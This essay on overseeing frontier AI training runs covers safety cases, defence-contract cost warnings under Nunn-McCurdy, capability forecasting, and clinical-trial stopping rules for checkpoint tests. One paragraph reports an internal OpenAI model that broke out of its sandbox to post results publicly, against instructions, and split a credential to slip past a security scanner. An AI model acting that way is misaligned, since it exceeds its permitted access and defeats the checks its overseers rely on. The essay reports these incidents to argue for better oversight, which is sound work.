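Reviewers may also not be independent. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company's own leaders hold the vetoes, and three vetoes may offer less protection than they seem to. If each reviewer has an even chance of noticing a flaw, three independent reviewers will all miss it one time in eight, while three who rely on the same reasoning could all miss it half the time.

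Dissent reports, too, need employees willing to oppose a run. In October 2026, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to the company's oversight bodies. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they acted within the company's norms and say the handling of their dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their side of the dispute, but if colleagues are afraid, dissent reports will be weaker whatever the reasons for the firings. The three urge OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let dissenters remain anonymous by having someone else represent them.

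Independent assessors would also come under pressure. The AI Futures Project expects companies to lobby them, and warns that a government could use a subjective risk estimate to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing power are cruder, but they apply equally to every company and violations are easier to prove, which is a good argument for keeping such a limit as a backstop.

The hardest objection to answer is that safety evidence, too, consists largely of measurements. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that misbehaved in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted them publicly on GitHub. In another case it split an access credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would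 not recognise it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the actions they missed were of low severity. Still, a safety case written before these incidents could have cited good test results and been wrong about both the model and the sandbox.

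A company can reduce this problem by stating the conditions under which its safety case holds. It might limit the case to models that score up to 175 on the index and work for no more than a day at a time in a particular sandbox. If a checkpoint scored 178, the approval would lapse and the run would stop until the reviewers accepted new evidence from the company.

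## What early warnings have achieved in large projects

A warning can improve a project only if it comes early enough to change something and somebody acts on it. US defence contracting has a long record of early warnings and official responses to them. Contractors have reported earned value to the Pentagon since the late 1960s, and a 1982 law requires officials to respond to large overruns. Projects that overrun early usually overrun at the end too, though early overruns predict final ones less precisely than project managers long believed, and they have seldom stopped a programme.

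### Does an early overrun last?

The cable contractor in the earlier example had a cost performance index (CPI) of 0.80 after laying 32 of 100 kilometres, which implied a final cost of $125 million. Contractors in this position often promise to make up the loss. The customer might do well to wait if indices often recovered, but if they hardly ever did, the customer could treat $125 million as roughly the real price and decide at once whether the cable was worth that much. The value of the warning therefore depends on how much the cumulative index, which covers all the work since the start, is likely to change from then on.

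*Cost Performance Index Stability* (Christensen and Heise, 1993) examined 155 contracts from 44 programmes, for products ranging from torpedoes to satellites. It counted a contract's index as stable from a given point if the highest and lowest values between there and the end differed by less than 0.20. The index was stable from the halfway point in 153 of the contracts, and from 20% complete in 134 (86%). It also tended to fall as work went on, so Christensen and Heise regarded the cost estimate calculated from it as a reasonable minimum for the final cost. According to Christensen's *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts*, the Pentagon had already concluded from a review of more than 500 contracts that recovery from an overrun was highly unlikely once a contract was 15% complete.

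Much of this stability is arithmetic, because each new month is a smaller share of the total and so moves a cumulative index less. Suppose a contractor works exactly to budget for the first 80% of a $100 million contract, then gets only 70 cents' worth of work from each dollar. The last $20 million of work costs $28.6 million, yet the cumulative CPI falls only to 0.92. When Christensen and Heise calculated the index over three months at a time, only 10 of the 155 contracts were stable in their second half.

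The 1993 result became a stricter rule of thumb that the CPI will not move by more than 0.10 from its value at 20% complete. A CPI that falls from 0.95 at 20% complete to 0.80 passes the 1993 test, because its range is 0.15, but it breaks the rule of thumb. On a $100 million contract, that fall raises the estimated cost from $105 million to $125 million.

*EAC Evaluation Methods* (Christensen and Templin, 2002) tested the stricter version on 240 contracts and confirmed it for most groups, but it tested only the average change. Among the 147 contracts that had finished by the end of 1991, the CPI moved by 0.085 on average, with a standard deviation of the same size, so many individual contracts probably moved by more than 0.10. The paper also describes the 1993 result as true of every contract, although 21 of the 155 had failed.

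Christensen and Templin thought managers might have become more realistic after the Pentagon cancelled the Navy's A-12 aircraft in 1991. In the older contracts, the average CPI fell from 0.996 at 20% complete to 0.951 at the end. In 52 contracts that began after 1991, it fell only from 0.977 to 0.964, which could be chance. However, only fairly short contracts could start after 1991 and finish in time for the study. The 41 contracts that began before the cancellation and ended after it did worst, finishing with an average CPI of 0.896.

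In 2008 Kym Henderson and Ofer Zwikael challenged the rule with data from 45 information technology and construction projects in Britain, Israel and Australia. Using the 0.10 test, they found that the index often settled only after a project was 80% complete. In *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts*, Petter, Ritschel and White (2015) applied both tests to 209 large US defence contracts from 1987 to 2012 and showed how much of the dispute came from the definitions.

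| Share of contracts with a stable CPI | From 20% complete | From 50% | From 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest values within 0.20 of each other | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| Final value within 0.10 of the current one | 56% | 76% | 92% |

The bottom row is the useful one for a manager who sees a CPI of 0.85 and wants to know what the final CPI will be. At 20% complete, the rule of thumb failed for 44% of contracts.

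Even these figures make early readings look more reliable than they are. Petter and colleagues dropped 165 of their initial 822 contracts because the contractor had moved to a new, larger budget partway through, which restarts the index. Earlier defence studies also dropped such contracts. The excluded contracts presumably include some of the worst overruns, and a manager in the middle of a contract can't know whether it will become one of those excluded.

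Cost estimates take longer to settle for new development work than for repeat production. *Analyzing stability of estimates at completion for long duration development efforts* (Vuu, Ritschel and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 development efforts that each lasted at least five years. Estimates came within 10% of the final figure only when the work was about 70% complete, compared with 50% and 55% in two earlier studies of broader samples. One programme's estimate changed by billions of dollars between monthly reports. Costs can also settle late outside weapons programmes. *Cost performance index stability* (Clayson, Thal and White, 2018) found that the index for environmental clean-up projects did not stabilise until 41% of the way through the schedule.

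In 21 completed aircraft programmes, on average, 85% of cost growth came in the second half of the planned development schedule (*Defense Acquisition Research Journal*, 2023). A good CPI in the first year of such a programme is therefore little reassurance about its final cost.

Petter and colleagues regard the longer period of instability as time in which officials can still improve the result. If no contract ever recovered, an early warning would be accurate, but managers could do little in response except cancel. An early overrun remains good evidence that a contract will finish over budget, but poor evidence of how far over, especially when the contractor is building something new.

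### A limit written into law

Unlike an ordinary earned value review, the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 can end a programme, which brings it closer to the limits that people now propose for AI training. It covers the Pentagon's largest programmes and applies to unit cost, which is the programme's cost divided by the number of items it will buy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a 2016 briefing for Congress, gives two levels of breach:

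| Breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | The Pentagon notifies Congress |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | The programme ends unless the defence secretary certifies it |

In 2006 Congress began measuring cost growth against the original baseline as well as the current one, because the Pentagon had been able to avoid a breach by revising its estimate. Suppose the Pentagon first estimated that a missile would cost $10 million, later revised the estimate to $13 million, and the cost is now $15.2 million. The cost has grown 17% over the current baseline, which only requires a notice to Congress, but 52% over the original, which puts the programme at risk. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) attributes 13 of the 17 breaches in the 2005 cost reports to the new comparison.

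Since 2009 the law has presumed that a critical breach ends a programme. To save it, the defence secretary must certify several things within 60 days of a formal cost report to Congress:

- the programme is essential to national security
- no cheaper alternative would meet the need
- the new cost estimates are reasonable
- the programme has a higher priority than those that will lose money to pay for it
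- its managers can control further cost growth.

The Pentagon must then restructure the programme to deal with the causes of the overrun. It also withdraws the programme's most recent milestone approval and needs a new one before it can sign most further contracts.

This reverses the burden of proof, as a safety case does, but the department that runs the programme also judges the case. The process can also take up to 255 days from a manager's first well-founded suspicion of a critical breach to the secretary's certificate, according to the Congressional Research Service. During the debate on an earlier version in 1981, Senator John Tower compared such reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". GAO found that nearly 40% of breaches came after the decision to start production, when there are fewer ways to change a programme.

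The indicator can also raise a false alarm. The Pentagon once cut its order for a small guided bomb from 24,000 to 12,600 because it expected to use fewer. The price of each bomb fell slightly, from $24,000 to $23,000. But the money already spent on development was now spread over fewer bombs, so the official unit cost rose by 17% and the programme was in breach.

### How often a breach ends a programme

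GAO counted 39 critical breaches from 1997 to 2009, and the Congressional Research Service counted 24 from 2007 to 2015. Using GAO's figures through 2006 and the Service's after that avoids double counting and gives a total of 53. The Service names four cancellations that followed from a breach: a naval missile defence system in 2001, an armed reconnaissance helicopter in 2008, and later the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a family of ground radios. That is about 8% of the breaches, which may be too high because GAO considers it unclear whether the breach caused the VH-71's cancellation.

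After the other 49 breaches, the programmes continued, at least at first. Some ended later for reasons that may have had little to do with the law. Of the 47 programmes in GAO's data, 18 breached more than once, including the F-35 fighter, which did so three times, and a missile-warning satellite system, which did so four times.

*Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, gives a slightly different ratio, with four terminations to 37 breaches. It counts the breaches as programmes, though 13 of the breaches were below the critical level and one of the four terminations came before the period they cover. This hardly changes the conclusion that crossing the limit nearly always led to a new plan and a bigger budget.

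Nunn-McCurdy breaches have become less common. There were about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 and 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). In its 2016 briefing, the Service found few analysts who credited the law with reducing them, and listed other possible causes, including tight budgets, better estimates and fewer new programmes.

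The law's thresholds were the same in June 2025 as in 2016. President Trump signed the next annual defence act on 18 December 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The act favours commercial products and gives officials more room to manage groups of programmes together, but War on the Rocks reports that Congress left out broader proposals to overhaul reporting. The article *FY26 NDAA* mentions an exemption from earned value requirements for "nontraditional" contractors, broadly those that do little defence work. If firms use the exemption widely, there will be fewer earned value records to learn from.

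### The Sentinel missile

The Sentinel is a nuclear missile meant to replace the 50-year-old Minuteman III. It had a critical cost breach in 2024, but the defence secretary certified the programme to continue. POGO puts the cost growth at 81%, more than three times the 25% threshold.

The breach still led the Pentagon to withdraw the Sentinel's approval for engineering and manufacturing development. Losey reported in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) that the Pentagon expected to decide on a new approval by the end of 2026. The Air Force also rethought the silos and may now buy land for 120 new ones, as Hadley reported in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (2026).

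In February 2026 GAO expected the Sentinel missile's first flight in March 2028, four years late (The Washington Times, 2026). The programme finished stacking an inert missile in September, and *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) gives a first-flight date some months earlier than GAO's. New cost figures were still not ready that month, according to *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* (Aviation Week). On 5 December an official said the new approval was near (Wolfe, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*, 2026).

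The Pentagon committed in 2024 to continuing with its replacement for the Minuteman missile, and more than a year and a half later it was still working out what the replacement would cost. Continuing may have been the right decision, since the Minuteman is old and a government that wants land-based missiles has few alternatives. But it is hard to see what cost figure would have changed that decision.

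### Escalation of commitment

It can be right to continue a project after a bad report, because the money already spent is gone and finishing may still be worth the remaining cost. Psychologists have also found a bias toward continuing, called escalation of commitment, in which decision-makers tend to put more into a failing course of action, particularly one they chose.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's financial officer. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while the others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. All of them then read how the chosen division had done over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. When the chosen division had done badly, students who had picked it gave it about $13.1 million on average, compared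 with about $9.4 million from those who had inherited the choice. When it had done well, who had picked it mattered much less.

The students were playing with imaginary money, so the experiment can't show how much of the Pentagon's record comes from this bias. The bias should also be weaker in defence secretaries, who tend to inherit their programmes, although the officials who advise them may have worked on a programme for years. The result still supports giving the decision to someone who did not start the project. In an AI company, that would exclude the executives who approved the run.

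### What earned value misses

A contractor earns the budgeted value of finished work regardless of its quality. If a third of a cable's joints are faulty, the cost performance index (CPI) stays the same until somebody tests them and the repair costs are recorded.

The schedule index (SPI) also doesn't show which tasks the crews have finished. The end date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another. Suppose the crews lay 40 kilometres of easy cable on time, but the permit for a river crossing on the critical path comes six months late. The SPI is 1.00, but the project is six months behind. The critical path can also shift. Once the permit arrives, a late transformer may hold up the project, and the SPI doesn't show that either. Petter and colleagues point out that the SPI always returns to 1.00 at the end of a contract, however late the work finishes,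 because by then the contractor has done everything planned. They cite research that found the SPI is no longer useful after about two-thirds of the work is done.

A deviation may also stem more from the plan than from the work. A 2017 RAND study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that Air Force programmes with extreme cost growth had typically won approval for development too early. For some 30 years, officials and analysts have blamed cost growth on unrealistically low initial estimates. A contractor can work efficiently and still have a very poor CPI if the budget was never plausible. A surprising result at a training checkpoint may likewise reflect a bad forecast.

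### What might carry over to training runs

The stability of the CPI is the finding least likely to carry over to training runs, because it depends heavily on cumulative averaging. A checkpoint's loss or benchmark score is a current reading, so it is more like the three-month index, which swung widely.

A company that changes its data or adds a stage of reinforcement learning has good reason to issue a new forecast. It should also keep the original and set a tolerance for each, as Nunn-McCurdy does, so that a series of reasonable revisions can't hide a large total change.

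The Pentagon's record suggests that a company will usually waive its own limit if it can do so by certifying that the run is important and well managed. Companies may do better than the Pentagon because they can resume a paused run, which should make pausing an easier decision than cancelling a weapon. But the review has to be quick. The reinforcement learning for the K2-Horizon model took 4.7 days, so a review process that can last 255 days could have ended long after the model was finished.

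Companies would have to pool records of past runs to learn whether early deviations predict anything in AI training. Each record would need the original forecast, every later revision, the readings at each checkpoint and the finished model's results on the tests that matter, such as tests of cyberattack skills. Companies would have to keep abandoned and replanned runs in the data, unlike the 165 contracts that Petter and colleagues dropped. A few runs won't be enough, because even if early readings were right in 18 runs out of 20, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

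Showing that the alarms change outcomes would be harder. The record would also have to include each decision that followed an alarm, the reasons for it and what happened next, so that researchers could compare runs that reviewers paused with similar runs they allowed to continue. After more than 40 years of Nunn-McCurdy reports, analysts still lack a clean comparison of this kind for weapons programmes, because the law applies to all large programmes at once.

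## How well capabilities can be forecast

Developers can forecast pretraining loss accurately across enormous increases in compute. Their forecasts of overall capability are less reliable, and their forecasts of the particular abilities that would make a model dangerous are much worse. When a model scores 60% on a test for which the company forecast 45%, either the model is unusual or the forecast was poor. The company's past forecasts help it judge which. A 15-point miss is a serious warning if those forecasts were usually off by 3 points, but it means very little if they were usually off by 12.

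### Predicting loss from small runs

Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more compute, and a scaling law is a formula for this curve. The simplest kind is:

loss = E + a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute. Engineers train several small models, measure their losses and choose the constants E, a and b that fit best. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. The rest of the formula is the gap above the floor, which shrinks by the same proportion every time compute grows tenfold. In this invented example, it shrinks by a fifth:

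| Compute | Gap above the floor | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 1.300 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 1.140 |
| 1,000,000 (the large run) | 0.262 | 0.762 (forecast) |

The engineers can work out the loss of a larger run from the three small runs. The loss drops by 0.200 and then by 0.160, so the second drop is 80% as large as the first. If that pattern continues for four more tenfold increases in compute, a run with 10,000 times as much compute as the third would have a loss of 0.762.

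Extrapolating so far magnifies small errors. If the third small run had finished at 1.135 instead of 1.140, a difference of 0.005, each drop would seem to be 82.5% of the previous one, and the forecast would fall by 0.044 to 0.718. This is a good reason to fit the curve to more than three runs.

Other versions of the formula have separate terms for model size and training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) used loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A company can use this version to decide whether to put its compute into a bigger model or more text.

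OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful forecast. OpenAI used training runs with up to 10,000 times less compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on a held-out sample of the company's own code. It made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss closely matched the prediction.

OpenAI also used models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems. A small model might solve a given problem only once in several hundred attempts, so OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the success rate, which makes improvements at such low rates visible. Other tasks were less predictable. For example, larger models had been doing worse at judging whether a bet had been sensible regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

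A scaling law describes one training recipe. If a company changes its training data or model design, the old constants may no longer apply, and the company has to run new small experiments to estimate them again. Scaling laws are therefore useful as a baseline for a single run whose recipe stays fixed, but much less useful for predicting what the company will train two years later.

### Why test scores are harder to predict

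A good forecast of loss doesn't guarantee a good forecast of test scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) investigates why, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

They followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score. The model first gives the correct answer a probability out of everything it could write next. Testers then ignore everything except the listed options and rescale the options' probabilities to add up to 100%. Finally, they mark the question right if the correct option has the largest share. An invented question with four options shows what can go wrong:

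| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 4% | 15% | 10% |
| Probability of the other two wrong answers together | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Correct answer's share of the four options | 42% | 36% | 63% |
| Mark | Right | Wrong | Right |

The probability of the correct answer doubles at each step, which a scaling law could describe. But the answer is marked right, then wrong, then right again, because the medium model has learned enough to give a common misconception a higher probability than the correct answer. To forecast the mark, a company would also have to predict the probability of each wrong answer.

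On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. After they rescaled the probabilities to the listed options, only 40% of the questions showed such a strong correlation, and marking answers simply right or wrong weakened it further. A score that gave partial credit did not restore the correlation. They suggest that researchers might also find scaling laws for the wrong answers.

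Tests of hacking or research skills often aren't multiple choice, but a steady trend can still be hard to see in the scores. Suppose a model has to get all 20 steps of a task right. If its reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95% and then to 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 12% to 36% and then to 82%. Someone who recorded only completed tasks would see a sudden leap. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier research showing that some apparent leaps come from this kind of scoring, or from testing a model too few times to catch its rare successes.

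Some later results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks can be predicted directly from training compute, without forecasting loss first. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast scores from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula.

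But a low average error can hide a large error on an important task. A forecaster who was wrong by 1 point on 65 tasks and by 66 points on the last would also have an average error of about 2 points. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites research in which only a minority of scaling laws for individual tasks extrapolated reliably. Post-training adds more uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which models with similar training compute performed very differently because developers had post-trained them differently.

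### Abilities that appear suddenly

Sometimes every small model fails at a task completely, which leaves no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned small models on examples of a task and found that, for some tasks, these models began to succeed at a smaller scale than models without the extra training. Using more examples lowered that scale further. By measuring how much it fell, the researchers could estimate the scale at which models without fine-tuning would begin to succeed.

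They tested the method on four benchmarks, including school mathematics. In some cases, it correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That range is far shorter than the 10,000 times for loss, but it could roughly cover the gap between two assessments under Anthropic's former policy, which required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. To use the method, however, the company would need training examples of the dangerous task and would have to deliberately teach it to small models.

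Chance also affects when an ability appears. A model's parameters start at random values determined by a number called the seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten runs of each size with different starting values. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, when a model learned which earlier parts of the text to use for the task. The paper builds on a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models of the same size may solve a task reliably or fail entirely, depending on the seed. Larger models succeed more often.

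Suppose a model learns a task in three of ten training runs and scores 95%, but scores 5% in the other seven. The average score is 32%, but no model scores near that. A company that trains its largest model only once should forecast a 30% chance that the model will have the ability, and plan for both outcomes. It is unclear whether frontier models vary this much, because testing this would mean repeating a very expensive run. The largest model in the study had about 1/900 as many parameters as the largest K2-Horizon model.

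Changes inside a model may give some warning that a capability is about to appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studied 30 small language models with identical designs but different random seeds, and predicted when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A component that attends to the preceding token forms before induction appears. The models formed this component in almost the same order as they learned induction (rank correlation 0.977). The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of training.

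Howe then tried to make the alarm fail by using an artificial language in which looking back one token was useful in itself. The component formed in all ten runs where the model could not learn induction, so all ten alarms were false. A stricter rule, based on a combination of parts of the mechanism, raised no false alarms.

This method depends on knowing what to look for. Researchers understand induction unusually well, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that methods for explaining how models work have lagged behind the models' capabilities. Researchers have no well-established early sign of this kind for an ability such as breaking into a company's network.

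### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, but in RL the model learns from its own attempts, which change as it improves. This makes it less obvious that one formula should hold throughout a run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

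R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the RL compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted the rest. For a larger model, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Three repeats of the same training method gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another.

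These forecasts cover a doubling or tripling of compute, when progress may already be levelling off. In a hypothetical run with a starting pass rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, C_mid at 10,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1, the formula gives a pass rate of 53% after 50,000 GPU-hours and 56% after 100,000. Someone who predicted no progress after 50,000 GPU-hours would be wrong by only 3 points, so an accurate forecast for the second half of such a run is fairly weak evidence for the curve.

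Khatri and colleagues' comparison of training methods is more impressive. They found that a method that performs better with little compute can level off at a lower score, and that they could often predict this from the early part of a run. But they measured success mainly on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. A company worried about hacking needs to know how RL on one kind of task will affect the model's skill at another.

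Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well early training results predict later ones in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, fitted curves to the first 200 steps, and then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Forecasts for mathematics held up well, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable.

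A simpler formula, in which each doubling of compute adds the same gain, fitted the first 200 steps about as well as the S-shaped curve. After that, the model trained on mathematics alone followed the simpler formula more closely, while the other model levelled off and fell increasingly short of it. A company with only the early data would have had little basis for choosing between a forecast of steady gains and one of a plateau.

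Cheng and colleagues found that even the direction of a training side effect can be hard to predict. When they gave two different models the same mathematics training, many of the models' scores on unrelated tasks moved in opposite directions. On one planning task, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a model's single-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9%. A safety team tracking only mathematics scores would have missed that gain.

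Research on game-playing agents also suggests caution. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted accurate curves in the game Craftax, but the best result for a given amount of compute did not follow one simple trend throughout training.

Pretraining loss may help predict what RL will achieve. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with lower pretraining loss performed better after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more text improved faster. The relationship between loss and performance was stronger after extensive RL than before RL began. This supports Kaplan's use of loss as an early warning, provided the company keeps its RL roughly constant. If it uses much more RL, as OpenAI did for o3, a forecast from loss alone will be too low.

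### Trends in overall capability

Averaging many tests cancels out some of the surprises in each, so a capability index should be easier to forecast than a single benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested forecasts of four such measures against past data. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the results available at a given date, checked them mainly against the following six months, then repeated this with later dates.

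On three of the measures, including Epoch's own index, progress had sped up. The best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for models trained to reason. But a forecaster could use the second line only after reasoning models had arrived. Reasoning models have gained about 14 index points a year, so someone who kept extending the old line would have missed an initial jump and then fallen a further 7 to 9 points behind each year.

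The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses unusual machine-learning problems and allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have trained their models less for these conditions. An index built mostly from programming and mathematics may therefore poorly forecast skills that are harder to reward automatically.

Individual companies also depart from the industry's trend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger points out that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later. A baseline for a company's next model should therefore use that company's own history, even though it has fewer data points.

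Experienced forecasters have also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the software engineering forecasts for 2026 she had made on 14 January already seemed much too conservative about a month later. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes a similar revision to METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete. The estimate fell from about seven months to about three and a half, which raises the implied growth from 3.3-fold a year to almost 11-fold.

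### When loss and capability diverge

In 2026, OpenAI's loss also fell faster than its earlier trend. Had it kept falling by 0.022 a year from the end of 2025, it would have been about 0.865 by November. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.761, according to 机器之心. The difference equals almost five years of progress at the old rate. OpenAI may still have forecast each run accurately from its own small experiments, which outsiders couldn't see.

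The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain highlight in their METR analysis of 24 November 2026 depends on how they drew the trend. Techkoll reports that other reasonable ways of drawing it give a fourfold to tenfold acceleration. Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own index showed a matching acceleration.

Index scores are noisy, but a sevenfold acceleration would be hard to miss. The best models would gain about 10 points in nine months at a rate of 14 points a year, and more than 70 at seven times that rate. A modest acceleration would be harder to distinguish from noise.

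METR had some reason to expect the index and the loss to move together, since loss probably reflects at least part of what makes a model intelligent. Its researchers' hypothesis about additional output tokens could explain why they didn't. OpenAI's progress before 2026 may have come mostly from better use of output, such as longer chains of reasoning, which fits what happened with o1 and o3. If so, and if its recent progress came more from pretraining, the index could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and then fell sharply.

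Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

A company can't work out what a model will be able to do from an accurate forecast of its loss, because the relationship between loss and capability changes. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is nearly right, though OpenAI did predict some of GPT-4's coding results from compute. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite a study that found performance on some tasks becomes predictable once loss falls below a certain value. But no one seems to have announced in advance the loss at which models would become expert hackers or solve famous mathematical problems.

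Supporters of a loss limit could reasonably argue that this uncertainty is the reason to have one, but it doesn't help them choose the number. A limit at 0.72 might come too late, and one at 0.65 might still be unnecessarily strict.

### Forecasts that outsiders can score

The best way to settle how much companies can predict would be to score forecasts they register before a run. A company could give an outside evaluator a sealed, dated file with its predictions of the model's loss, index score and results on a fixed set of dangerous-capability tests at each checkpoint. Each forecast would need a range that the company is 80% confident will contain the result. The evaluator would score the original forecast even if the company later revised it. Howe similarly recorded predictions in advance, though only for small models.

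If an ability may appear suddenly, the forecast needs to be a probability instead of a range. The evaluator could score the forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the ability appears and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A company that gave a 20% chance would score 0.04 if the ability didn't appear and 0.64 if it did.

About 80% of results should fall inside a company's 80% ranges. If the true rate were only 60%, at least 16 out of 20 results would still fall inside them about one time in 20, so 20 independent forecasts would usually expose the overconfidence, but they would have to come from different runs. A company could also protect its record by giving very wide ranges, so the evaluator should penalise width and check whether the forecasts beat a simple rule, such as assuming that the next model will improve as much as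 the last one did.

OpenAI could answer Yudkowsky's objection in the same way, by listing the abilities it expects at losses of 0.70 and 0.68 and giving a probability for each. It could keep the most sensitive forecasts sealed until the run ended. Evaluators could publish how often companies' forecasts were right without revealing the losses or test scores, so commercial secrecy is not a good reason to refuse.

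## How reliably checkpoints reveal danger

Testing a model at every checkpoint gives a company more chances to catch a problem, but it also makes a false alarm more likely. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each test through bad luck, and the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 tests (1 − 0.95^20).

### Stopping rules from clinical trials

Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem. The committee overseeing a drug trial wants to look at the results before the end, because if the drug clearly works, patients on a placebo are missing an effective treatment. But if the committee looks five times and stops at the first p-value below 5%, a useless drug will seem to have an effect about 14% of the time. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug does nothing.)

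Statisticians therefore treat the 5% as an error budget for the whole trial and spread it over the interim looks. A well-known scheme that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979 sets very strict boundaries early on and relaxes them later:

| Look | p-value needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 4.1% |

Early results in a clinical trial come from few patients and vary widely, so the monitoring committee stops the trial only for an overwhelming effect. By the final analysis, the threshold for stopping is almost the usual 5% significance level. A later refinement of this method sets how much of the trial's allowed false-positive risk the committee may have used by each stage, which lets it add or reschedule analyses. A company training a frontier model would need that flexibility too, since an incident may call for an unplanned test.

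Five independent tests would give a false alarm 23% of the time. The trial's rate is only 14% because each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results are correlated. With 20 looks, the rate is about 25%, compared with 64% for independent tests. Checkpoint results are also correlated, because the checkpoints come from one model and are usually tested on the same questions. If a faulty question makes the model look dangerous, it may do so at every checkpoint, and 20 alarms in a row would then be little more evidence of danger than one.

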